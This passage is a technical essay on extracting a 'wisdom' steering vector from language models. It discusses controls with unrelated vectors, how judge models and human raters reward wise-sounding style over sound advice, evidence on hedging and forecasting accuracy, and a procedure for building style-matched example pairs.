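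Removing style from the wisdom vector before using it, which a later section discusses, may not prevent steering from changing the style of the answer. Adarsh and colleagues steered at the middle layers, where their behaviour vectors were on average almost at right angles to the vectors for aspects like formality and reasoning depth, but the tone still changed. (These averages could hide positive and negative overlaps that cancel out.) A vector may therefore contain very little style at the layer where it is added and still change the style of the answer, because later layers transform its effect.

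### Comparing with an unrelated vector of equal size

If vectors for unrelated behaviours can make text sound like an oracle, a higher wisdom score after steering doesn't show that the vector represents wisdom. The researcher also needs to steer with an unrelated vector of the same size and compare how much the score rises.

| Condition | Average wisdom score | Sound recommendations |
|---|---|---|
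| No steering | 50 | 60% |
| Unrelated vector | 62 | 58% |
| Wisdom vector | 70 | 61% |

Of the 20 points the wisdom vector appears to add, the middle row shows that 12 may come from any push of that size. The other 8 seem to depend on the vector, but they probably reflect a change in style, since the recommendations hardly improved.

Raj ran controls of this kind for his seven behaviours, replacing the trait vector in each setting with 20 random vectors of the same length. The trait vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, and the random ones raised it by almost nothing. So what a vector is made from matters, at least on multiple-choice questions. But Raj scored the random vectors only on the target behaviours, and Adarsh and colleagues compared steered text only with unsteered text. Neither study shows how much metaphor or ambiguity a random vector would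 produce.

A random vector may also be too easy to beat. *SteerCheck* (2026) argues that two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so it matches them by KL divergence, which measures how much steering changes the model's probabilities for the next token. Raj also adjusted each random vector until it disturbed the model about as much as the trait vector did on prompts about other behaviours, and the trait vectors still did far better. For wisdom, it would make sense to match the vectors on ordinary questions that don't ask for advice.

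Another common control is to swap the positive and negative text in about half of the pairs, chosen at random, and extract the vector again. *SteerCheck* found that the new vector can keep much of the original direction. To see why, suppose the difference within every pair is exactly v. After swapping, some differences are v and the others are −v, so their average is a small multiple of v. If the researcher rescales that average to the original length, the result is either the original vector v or its exact opposite.

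A vector for some other trait is probably the best comparison for the wisdom vector, because it comes from real text and changes the output in ways the model can express. The trait has to be unrelated to wisdom. A preference for immediate rewards would be a poor choice, since impatience is part of what people mean by foolishness, but a vector for whether the model claims to browse the web should be fine. Steering with the wisdom vector in reverse would also help. If steering the model towards foolishness also raises its wisdom score, the score is responding to steering itself rather than its direction.

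Even without steering, most models would probably tell Maria to keep her savings, and a vector can't improve advice that is already sound. The experiment should therefore use questions on which the unsteered model often recommends the worse option, and someone should decide which option is worse before reading any answers.

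## How human and model judges score wise-sounding answers

Steering studies usually measure a trait by having a language model rate each answer. In the persona-vector pipeline, the same kind of judge also helps choose the example texts used to build the vector. If the judge scores answers higher for sounding wise, this bias affects both the vector and its test.

### How a judge's preference gets into the vector

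A hypothetical judge scores wisdom by giving every answer 20 points, then adding 50 if the wording is reflective and 20 if the recommendation is sound. Of the four answers to Maria, the reflective advice to keep her savings scores 90 and the reflective advice to invest them scores 70. The blunt advice to keep them scores 40, and the blunt advice to invest them scores 20.

The pipeline's filter has a cut-off of 50. With this judge, a pair passes only if the "wise" prompt produces a reflective answer and the "unwise" prompt produces a blunt one, regardless of what the answers recommend.

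Suppose that before filtering, 80% of the "wise" answers are reflective and 80% are sound, while 30% of the "unwise" answers are reflective and 40% are sound. If wording and soundness are unrelated within each set, the filter widens the style gap from 50 points to 100 and leaves the quality gap at 40. With the lengths used earlier (4 for the style effect and 1 for the quality effect, at right angles), the filter meant to make the examples cleaner makes the vector worse, lowering its cosine with quality from 0.20 to 0.10.

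Suppose the unsteered model writes reflectively half the time, gives sound advice 60% of the time, and has an average score of 57. Steering raises the share of reflective answers to 90% without changing the advice, and the average score rises to 77. The 20-point gain shows only that the vector reproduces the manner the judge selected.

If the judge gave 50 points for soundness and 20 for reflective wording, the same filter would select answers mainly for the soundness of their recommendations and improve the vector. The filter's effect depends on these two weights, which can't be determined from a trait score alone. Using a different model for the final test helps only if that model has different preferences. Projecting the steered answers onto the vector isn't an independent check, because the vector comes from texts that the first judge approved.

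### Where a judge's ratings and a model's choices diverged

Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini both to filter their examples of altruism and to rate the steered answers, and they acknowledge the "potential circularity". But they also recorded the steered model's decisions in simple economic games, so we can compare the ratings with something more concrete.

Some of the decisions changed as intended. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and chooses how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with steering, so a judge-filtered vector can change what a model does. Altruism may be an easy case, because the vector came from prompts for advice that puts other people first.

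In the Apology Game, the model has caused another player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. At the strongest setting, the altruism rating was three times its unsteered value, but the payment rose by only half. These figures are hard to compare, since a rating of 60 doesn't have to mean three times as much altruism as a rating of 20.

More worryingly, steering towards forgiveness raised the ratings in every game, but the model's choices became *less* forgiving in several of them. In one, a Trust Game, the model decides how much money to send to a player who has previously kept everything. The money triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. The strongly steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. Without steering, it more often sympathised with the other player's difficulties and focused on what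 it might gain by investing.

The judge wasn't clearly wrong about the Trust Game, because you can forgive someone and still lend them less. Its ratings are harder to defend in the punishment game, where the model could pay $5 to take $15 away from a player who had taken more than a fair share. There too, the forgiveness ratings rose while the model's choices became less forgiving. A judge scoring wisdom could make the same mistake and give higher scores to advice as it got worse.

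Since steering changed the words and the choices together, we can't tell from these games how many points the judge gives for length, confidence or tone. To measure that, a researcher has to keep the recommendation fixed and change only the wording. The judge could rate the same advice to Maria in 25 words and in 100, with and without hedges, and in a calm or an excited tone. It should also rate good and bad advice written in the same style, to measure the effect of quality. For the invented judge, this test would give a style effect of 50 points and a quality effect of 20, which would be reason enough for a researcher not to use that judge.

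Researchers more often check the model judge against human ratings. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions and collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 participants. Human and model ratings of text quality had an average correlation of 0.776, though individual correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985. The same model wrote the texts and rated how comprehensible they were. High agreement with people is reassuring for comprehensibility, which depends on whether readers can understand the text. But readers can be wrong about whether advice is good, so a model that agrees with them about wisdom may be making the same mistakes.

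### What people take for wisdom

People will judge how wise someone is without seeing any of that person's decisions. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024), about 2,700 people received short descriptions of characters such as a scientist, a teacher, a politician and a 75-year-old. They compared the characters on 19 ways of handling a difficult choice with no clear right answer, then rated how wise each one was.

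The answers fell into two groups. One, which the researchers call reflective orientation, includes thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. The other, socio-emotional awareness, includes caring about other people's feelings and considering their perspectives. Wisdom ratings correlated at 0.47 with reflective orientation and 0.23 with socio-emotional awareness. When two characters seemed equally reflective, the more caring one usually got a slightly lower wisdom rating, except among the most reflective characters. The highest ratings went to characters who seemed to have both qualities.

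Recognising that one might be wrong belonged to the second group. If this carries over to text, a calm and logical manner might make an answer seem wiser than a few uses of "perhaps" would. This is a guess, because the participants rated people rather than writing. The reflective qualities also go beyond style, since someone who thinks before acting and learns from experience may well make better decisions. But as with humility, a writer can imitate the signs of these qualities.

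Readers may even find meaningless sentences profound. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked 279 students to rate the profundity of sentences that websites had assembled from random buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and about a quarter of the students gave an average above 3.

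A later experiment with 114 people added other kinds of statements. Motivational quotations averaged 3.05, while plain truths like "Newborn babies require constant attention" averaged 1.44. Vague statements, half of them random and half real tweets by Deepak Chopra, averaged 2.72. The participants may have understood the plain truths perfectly well, since those aren't profound, and the instructions had encouraged them to think about what each statement might mean. But "keep it in the bank" is also a plain truth, and a judge looking for depth will probably mark it down too. If steering makes a model more metaphorical and ambiguous, as Adarsh and colleagues found, some judges may reward it for this.

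Choosing raters who reason well might help a little. In the experiment with 114 people, those who did better on a set of reasoning problems rated the vague statements lower (a correlation of −0.33) but weren't clearly harsher on the motivational quotations. The amount by which a person rated the quotations above the vague statements correlated with reasoning at 0.23. In a fourth study, with 232 people, that correlation was only 0.10, and the better reasoners were somewhat harsher on both kinds of statement.

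### Preferences between pieces of advice

Several studies have asked people to rate advice from language models alongside advice from human experts. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer 50 questions from ten newspaper advice columns. About 400 participants each read one question with the columnist's answer and GPT-4's, without knowing who wrote which. Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall.

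ChatGPT's answers were also about twice as long, averaging 281 words against 142. Howe and colleagues therefore ran a second survey in which they told ChatGPT to write no more than the columnist had, and its answers then averaged 143 words. ChatGPT won on every question again. The published test statistics imply that about 73% of the participants thought its answer was better.

So length alone doesn't explain the preference. Tone, structure or vocabulary might, or ChatGPT may have given better advice. Howe and colleagues don't report how often the two answers recommended the same thing. When both answers made the same recommendation, any preference must have come from how they explained or expressed it. Nobody checked whether the advice worked, so the survey measures only perceived quality.

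The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 participants in a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. Even the ratings of correctness were opinions, since these dilemmas have no answer key. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which could explain part of the difference. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised treating such findings with caution because the column's questions are so difficult.

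A similar dispute followed *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in which 299 US adults rated moral explanations without knowing their source. They rated GPT-4's as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than undergraduates'. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style.

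Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to keep style out of the comparison by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example before it answered 20 other dilemmas from his column. When participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness, their ratings of GPT-4's and Appiah's advice did not differ significantly (d = 0.08). When participants saw both and chose the more useful one, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time.

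That is well below the 73% in Howe and colleagues' second survey, as we would expect if style had produced part of ChatGPT's lead. However, the two studies used different columnists and asked different questions. Meincke and colleagues also didn't compare GPT-4's advice with and without the example, and one example may not have been enough to match Appiah's style. The drop therefore suggests that style contributed to the lead, but we can't tell from it how much.

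### Whether experts with a rubric do better

Laypeople may be impressed by style, but there is some evidence that trained raters with a rubric can look past it. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (2026) describes a study in which Kim and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep with those of sleep specialists. Laypeople rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathic and more helpful. Professionals agreed that they were more empathic but found the specialists' answers more helpful. The professionals apparently separated how an answer sounded from how helpful it was, in a field where they knew a good deal about what works.

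Expert judgements have been less decisive in ethics. Meincke and colleagues recruited a panel of academics and clergy, 11 of whom chose between the two sources. They preferred GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but with so few experts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. The researchers asked them only which advice was more useful and gave them no rubric.

Experts can respond to irrelevant cues too. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed clinicians rated psychological advice from GPT-4 and experts in a Swedish newspaper column. They couldn't tell which was which, but they gave higher marks for scientific quality and empathy to the advice they believed an expert had written. This could be a bias towards experts, or the clinicians may have guessed "expert" whenever they liked the advice.

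An experiment that changes the source label can show whether the label affects people's ratings. When Meincke and colleagues showed laypeople both pieces of advice, 46.3% preferred Appiah's when the source was hidden and 53.2% when it was disclosed. *Me vs. the machine?* (2025) also reports that participants rated ChatGPT's advice more positively only when they weren't told where it came from. Judges who score steered answers therefore shouldn't be told which ones are steered.

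Agreement among raters, which researchers often cite in support of a rubric, shows only that the raters respond to the same thing. Diallo and colleagues' participants agreed well about the steered texts, with intraclass correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 (1 would mean perfect agreement). But two copies of the invented judge would agree perfectly and still prefer the reflective advice to invest over the blunt advice to keep the savings. Trained raters who agree about wise reasoning might also prefer the reflective advice, particularly if their rubric includes marks for mentioning several perspectives.

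The rubric's questions are therefore more important than how well its raters agree. In Maria's case, raters could judge how much of her emergency money would still be available, and whether she could pay her rent if she lost her job next year. They can answer both questions from the recommendation and the facts. If they had to judge whether the adviser "considered the risks" instead, the reflective answer in favour of investing could earn marks just by mentioning that the restaurant might struggle.

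### Scoring the choice instead of the impression

The simplest alternative to a rating is a forced choice between two options. Someone writes the questions, decides from the stated facts which option is better, and records this before any model answers. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the better option. Half the questions should list the better option first, in case steering makes the model pick A or B more often regardless of content.

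In the answer key, the bolder option should also be right as often as the cautious one. A wisdom vector may make a model more cautious, and if the cautious option is right in 80% of the questions, a model that always says no will score 80% without weighing anything. Caution is right in Maria's case, so the set could also include a version in which she has another $200,000 in the bank and good reasons to expect the restaurant to succeed.

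Raj's results suggest that effects on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free text, so it is better to let the model write its answer in full and then extract the decision. Sun and Zhang did this for their games, again with GPT-4.1-mini. Finding a dollar amount in an answer is much easier than rating its altruism, and depends less on the judge's taste. Strong steering sometimes made the model's reasoning contradict its final choice, so the scoring rules should specify in advance which one counts.

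Forecasts provide an answer key that nobody has to write. The model gives a probability p that something will happen, and once the outcome is known, one can compute the Brier score:

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For events that happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who always says 80% gets an average of 0.16, while one who always says 50% gets 0.25. Sounding balanced earns nothing, and "the restaurant may or may not thrive" can't be scored at all until the model turns it into a number.

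A single forecast can do well by luck, so this method needs many questions, and they must resolve after the model's training data ends. It also covers only part of good judgement. A model could correctly give the restaurant a 70% chance of surviving and still advise Maria badly, because the remaining 30% would cost her everything she has. (Whether cautious language goes with more accurate forecasts is a matter for the next section.)

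When advice has no clear answer key, a person or a model can remove the wording before it is rated by reducing each answer to what it tells the user to do, in a fixed format. The judge sees only this summary and the facts of the case. Both answers that tell Maria to keep her savings become "Keep the $9,000 in the bank", so they have to get the same score. The summary must keep conditions that change the advice, such as the limit in "invest at most $1,000", but it should drop hedges that don't. A second person should check some of the summaries against the originals, because tone can also influence the summariser, which might turn bad advice into something more sensible.

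One could apply this method to Howe and colleagues' 50 questions by showing people only the recommendations. If they still preferred ChatGPT's, that would be evidence that its recommendations were better. If the preference disappeared, it must have come from the explanations or the manner of the full answers.

The ratings of the full answers are also worth keeping, because comparing them with the ratings of the recommendations alone shows how much the wording contributed. The invented judge scores the reflective advice to invest at 70 as written and at 20 with only the recommendation left, so 50 of the 70 points came from how it sounded.

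## When hedging and reflective wording go with better decisions

A wisdom direction that is mostly style could still be useful if the style leads to better decisions. People may write "perhaps" because they have noticed something that could go wrong, in which case hedging is a sign of good judgement. The text a language model writes also becomes part of its input, so a reflective phrase early on can change what it does next. If either of these holds for wisdom, removing the style from the direction would also remove something valuable.

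Forecasting is a good place to test the claim about people, because events eventually show who was right.

### Hedging in forecasters' explanations

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied Good Judgment Open, a public website where people estimate the probability of world events and can explain their reasons. They kept 55,099 forecasts with written explanations by 2,284 people and ranked these people by Brier score, adjusted so that nobody gained by choosing easy questions. Then they compared the writing of the best 500 with that of the worst 500.

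The best forecasters hedged more, with a larger share of uncertain statements and more tentative words, and both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. They also wrote more (69 tokens per explanation, compared with 47), used more numbers, and quoted other texts and referred to past events more often.

The paper doesn't report how large the difference in hedging was, but the accuracy of its classifiers gives a rough idea. Using only the text, they distinguished a top-500 forecaster from a bottom-500 one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only hedging, quotation and attention to the past or future was right 65.5% of the time. In a version based on three-word phrases, "it seems unlikely" was a strong sign of skill, while "it will be" was a sign of less skill.

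A second dataset in the same paper shows the opposite pattern. It contains 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings. This time, Zong and colleagues compared each forecast's error with the same analyst's usual error, and the more accurate forecasts contained *fewer* uncertain statements. They suggest that skilled people hedge more in general, but that each person is more often right when they feel more certain. Among the 19 analysts, those who hedged more had somewhat smaller errors (a correlation of −0.24 between hedging and error), but that is far too few people to settle whether skilled people hedge more.

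So a writer who uses "perhaps" may be a better forecaster, even though the particular forecast it appears in may be less likely to be right. In the persona-vector pipeline, one model writes both the wise and the unwise answers, so the more relevant comparison is between hedged and unhedged forecasts by the same analyst. Even that isn't a very close match, because the analysts presumably hedged when they had doubts, while the model hedges because a prompt told it to be wise.

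*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) examines the explanations forecasters gave in two sets of tournaments run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The 2019 tournament supplied 27,507 explanations by 485 people the organisers had hired online. The earlier set, from 2010 to 2015, supplied 69,263 forecasts and 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters. The table shows how strongly three features of the explanations correlated with accuracy.

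| Feature | 2019 | 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words | 0.17 | 0.03 |

A comparison class is a set of similar past cases that a forecaster can use to estimate how often something happens. Dialectical complexity measures how much a writer addresses conflicting points of view rather than only giving reasons for one side. The correlations with accuracy are small to moderate. Squaring them shows that tentative words accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy in 2019 and almost none in the earlier tournament, where comparison classes accounted for about 10%. In 2019, tentative words also didn't predict accuracy significantly better than the length of the explanation did.

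The earlier tournament provides better evidence about cause because its organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. Training improved accuracy by about 0.09 standard deviations, but trained forecasters used roughly 8% fewer tentative words than untrained ones, after adjusting for length. Working in a team raised both accuracy and tentativeness. Training therefore can't help mainly by increasing hedging, and hedging doesn't change consistently with accuracy.

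In 2019, forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, and another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017. The second explanation contains no hedging, but it gives a starting point for estimating a probability. Maria's adviser could likewise ask bluntly how many first restaurants last five years.

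Comparison classes and dialectical complexity are closer to judgement than tentative words are, but software scored both from the text, so the scores still partly reflect style. The comparison-class score came from a classifier that detects words like "year", "average" and "between", and it had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings. A writer could use such words to raise the score without making any useful comparison.

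Zong and colleagues ran a limited test of whether wording predicts skill better than past results do, ranking new forecasters on the text of their first explanation. Of the 100 highest-ranked people, between 64 and 67 were in the better half overall, depending on the classifier. Ranking by the Brier score of the same first forecast found 62. But the score of a single forecast depends heavily on luck, so it is a weak baseline, and a difference of a few people in 100 could easily be chance. Neither study tested whether the text adds anything to a long track record.

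Hedges carry more information when each stands for a fairly definite probability. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2018) took 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports and translated words such as "likely" into numbers. The forecasts were very well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the words implied. They were also underconfident, so these analysts would have done better with slightly stronger language.

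### When a model's hedges match its uncertainty

A person's hedges may reflect their doubts. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) used short factual questions to test whether language models' hedges also reflect uncertainty.

One of the two measures was verbal uncertainty, which is how doubtful an answer sounds. It equals 1 minus the probability that a listener would give to the claim after hearing the answer, as estimated by a judge model. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth".

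Semantic uncertainty is how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. The researchers group answers that mean the same thing and compute the entropy

−Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all of ten answers name Bournemouth, the entropy is 0. If five name Bournemouth and five name Reading, it is 0.69. A model can write a confident "Bournemouth" in both cases.

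The average correlation between how uncertain a model sounded and the entropy of its answers was about 0.3 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 0.60 for a larger one. For the smaller Llama model, it ranged from 0.59 on one dataset to 0.05 on another. Part of the mismatch comes from how Ji and colleagues measured uncertainty, because a model that says "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain but has an entropy near 0. But there were also many wrong answers that sounded sure and had high entropy.

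Even so, hedging by these models was a weak signal of a possible mistake, which fits what Zong and colleagues found within individual analysts. When Ji and colleagues used verbal uncertainty alone to detect wrong answers, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, depending on the model and dataset. Adding verbal uncertainty to semantic uncertainty improved the AUROC in most cases.

Ji and colleagues then extracted a hedging vector by taking the difference between the mean activations for the questions that had produced the most and the least hedged answers, measured at each question's last token. Adding the vector made answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them less so. The two sets contain different questions, so the vector may also include whatever makes a question obscure, but it works on other datasets too.

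To reduce confident errors, they didn't simply add the vector everywhere. They used a detector to find answers that were likely to be wrong, and set the steering strength for each question to

α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty

with both measures rescaled, a minimum of 0 and a fixed maximum. A model that already sounded as uncertain as it was got no push. The table shows the average percentages over three datasets, before and after steering.

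| Model | Confident wrong answers | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

No model gave more correct answers after steering. In the smaller Llama model, the share of wrong answers, hedged or not, fell by 6.7 percentage points, mostly because the model refused to answer. Another 3.4% of answers stayed wrong but became hedged. The share of correct answers fell by 2.1 points.

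But declining to answer can be a better decision than guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. Steering then helps this model if 6.7c is greater than 2.1, which means a wrong answer must do at least about a third as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is easy to believe in medicine or personal finance. This result is probably the best evidence that changing a model's wording can improve its decisions, if we count the decision whether to answer.

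Two details limit what it implies for wisdom. When Ji and colleagues replaced the hedging vector with random vectors in the smaller Llama model, confident errors still fell by about 4 of the 10 points, so part of the effect came from disturbing doubtful answers in any way. More importantly, the method depends on measuring the model's uncertainty about each question separately. A wisdom vector added at a fixed strength doesn't use such a measurement, so it would push the model to hedge just as much when Maria has another $200,000 in the bank as when the $9,000 is all she has.

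Semantic uncertainty can be wrong too. If a model has learned a mistake thoroughly, it will repeat the same wrong answer ten times, and the entropy will be 0. Ji and colleagues found some errors of this kind, and nothing in their method would add a hedge to those answers.

### How words like "wait" can change an answer

Some recent models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and reflective words there can have an effect that they can't have in a finished answer.

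After a model writes "wait", a likely continuation is a criticism of the previous step followed by a second attempt. The second attempt adds computation, because each new token passes through all the layers, and the model can use the intermediate results it writes down. The word "wait" helps only by making this kind of continuation more likely.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of reflective wording preceding a better answer. A model is given a riddle about what has cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and rivers but no water. It first considers a city without residential buildings, then writes "Wait", suggests something that displays cities, and eventually arrives at a map. If it had stopped before "Wait", it would have been left with a poor idea.

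Venhoff and colleagues looked for vectors behind this behaviour in models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger model R1. They collected the models' reasoning on 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label passages by behaviour, such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty or testing an example. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the passages with that label and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They included the token just before each passage because the model switches to the new behaviour there.

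On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The uncertainty vector worked the same way. The two vectors overlap moderately, perhaps because expressions of doubt often come before a change of approach.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the text showed each behaviour, but didn't report whether the answers improved. More backtracking could mean more corrected mistakes or more abandoned good ideas. The labelled text also includes some empty phrases. In a problem about drawing hearts from a deck of cards, GPT-4o labelled "Hmm, let's see" as an expression of uncertainty, though the phrase doesn't identify anything the model is uncertain about. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* describes directions that push a model towards either over-thinking or incisive thinking, which suggests that reflection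 can be excessive.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compares models' accuracy on 25 tasks when they answer immediately and when a prompt tells them to reason step by step. Written reasoning raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The benefit depended on the task. On a set of school maths problems, Llama went from 9% to 85%, because it could write down the intermediate sums. The four tasks on causes, common sense and general knowledge are probably closer to advice, and on these the average gain was 3 points for Llama and less than 1 for Qwen. Both models got worse at recommending films. So written reasoning helps most when the problem has steps that build on one another, and we shouldn't assume it helps as much with a question about a friend's restaurant. (These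 are fairly small models, and a stronger one might make better use of its reasoning on such questions.)

Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to get the benefit of written reasoning without having the model write it. They copied activations from the written reasoning, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and checked which led to the correct answer. For each question, they averaged the activations that worked and subtracted half the average of those that didn't. They then rotated the last activation of the immediate-answer prompt to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. Both models did better than with written reasoning, and they wrote only about 19 tokens per question.

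This isn't a practical way to improve a model, since sorting the activations requires knowing the correct answers. The directions may even contain the answers. In a further test, more relevant to reflective wording, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task. With this shared direction, accuracy was 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen, so the gain disappeared.

A general habit of deliberating should survive that averaging, whereas the content of the reasoning about each question should mostly cancel. The result therefore suggests that the content, rather than the habit, improved the answers. But the test may be too harsh, because rotating an activation all the way to a shared direction also erases some of what the model had computed about the question. Mehrafarin and Konstas mention earlier work in which a single vector raised accuracy, and other work in which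 one shortened the reasoning, so general vectors for reasoning can have some effect.

### Training a model to imitate reflection

The best argument that style matters comes from distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) is trained on text written by a larger one (the teacher). The student picks up the teacher's style as well as its methods. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a student of DeepSeek R1 used human-sounding expressions and logical connectors about as often as R1 did.

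Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tested whether imitating the style of successful reasoning is enough to improve a student model's performance. They identified patterns of structure and vocabulary in successful reasoning, then made artificial texts that copied those patterns. Student models trained on the artificial texts performed about as well as those trained on real ones. Performance increased even when the researchers altered the artificial texts to lead to wrong answers.

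So a model can become better at reasoning by imitating how reasoning looks. This is a serious problem for the view that style is only contamination. It would be less surprising if the students had learned a habit, such as checking a result before moving on, because a model can learn to check even from an example where the check goes wrong. The "style" that Lippmann and Yang copied includes the structure of the reasoning as well as its tone. The students also had time to use any such habit, since they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

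Other studies have found that student models copy the appearance of reasoning without its purpose. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares the number of tokens that models use on a problem with the time that people need for it. The correlation was 0.64 for the teacher models, which tended to write more about problems that people find harder. The students mainly copied the length of the teachers' reasoning and lost much of this match with difficulty. They still answered 90% of the problems correctly on average, so a model can be accurate even when the length of its reasoning is a poor match for the difficulty of the problem. But readers can infer little about a question's difficulty from how long such a model reasons.

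Yang, Huang and colleagues are more sceptical. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, they argue that small models' gains come more from imitating format than from real mathematical understanding. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that solutions polished by a stronger model often got higher quality ratings, yet training a small model on them could make it perform worse than training it on solutions it had written itself. So a judge's approval of reflective text, which may already be an unreliable guide to good advice, is also an unreliable guide to which texts will improve a model.

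A prompt can even script reflection in advance. One of the prompts in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tells a model to use a wrong method, state a specific wrong answer, retract it with a phrase like "That can't be right", and then solve the problem properly. The result would look like a model catching its own mistake, although the prompt specified both the mistake and the retraction. The paper also notes that stronger steering towards a reasoning style can make the answers less correct.

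### What this means for a wisdom direction

Reflective wording can improve a decision if it comes before the decision and leads to a step that could change it. In Maria's case, a useful "wait" might lead the model to work out that $9,000 covers three months, and then to ask how she would pay her rent in the fourth. The phrase "taking the longer view" doesn't lead to any particular calculation. A model that reasons first has usually settled on a recommendation by the time it writes its answer, so making only the answer more reflective comes too late to help. The effect is less clear for a model that answers directly, because the reflective phrases come before the recommendation and could still influence it.

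One could test this by adding a wisdom vector only while the model reasons in one run, and only while it writes the final answer in another. If reflective wording works by starting further computation, the share of sound recommendations should rise in the first run but not in the second. The experiment would also need a vector that makes the reasoning equally long without making it more reflective, since the extra tokens might help on their own.

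Hedging can accompany good judgement, even when it doesn't improve the decision, if it varies with the writer's actual doubts. Suppose a model gives sound advice on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. If it hedges on 10% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, its hedges help the reader decide when to get a second opinion. If a wisdom vector makes it hedge on 80% of both, the reader loses that information, even though the answers sound more thoughtful overall.

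The usual way of extracting a trait makes the second outcome more likely. A system prompt that asks for wisdom applies to every question, whether or not the model has reason for doubt, and averaging over the answers removes any variation in hedging between questions. The vector retains only how much the instruction increased hedging on average.

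## Building style-matched pairs and removing style from a direction

A researcher can keep style out of a wisdom direction either by writing the example texts so that each style appears equally often in the wise and unwise sets, or by taking a direction from ordinary texts and removing the style from it afterwards. Nobody seems to have published a wisdom direction made either way, so the procedure below borrows from work on other traits, and its numbers are invented.

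### A procedure for matched pairs

1. Choose cases whose facts settle the answer, and write the answer key before anyone writes advice. Give each case a second version, in which changed facts make the other option better.
2. Write a bare recommendation for each option, with one reason.
3. Have a writer put each recommendation into the same four registers (say reflective, blunt, formal and chatty) at a set length. The writer shouldn't see the key, or the bad advice may come out sounding foolish.
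4. Fill every cell of the crossed design. Sixty cases with two versions, two options and four registers make 960 answers.
5. Train a classifier to predict soundness from nothing but length, hedges and function words like "but" and "of", and test it on cases it hasn't seen. It should do no better than chance. Then ask readers who haven't seen the key which option each answer recommends. They should nearly always get it right.
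6. Within each register, subtract the average activation on unsound answers from the average on sound ones. Then average these differences across the registers.
7. Keep at least one whole register and a few whole subject areas, such as health, out of step 6.
8. Test the direction on the answers kept out. Then steer with it and count how often the model chooses the better option in new cases.

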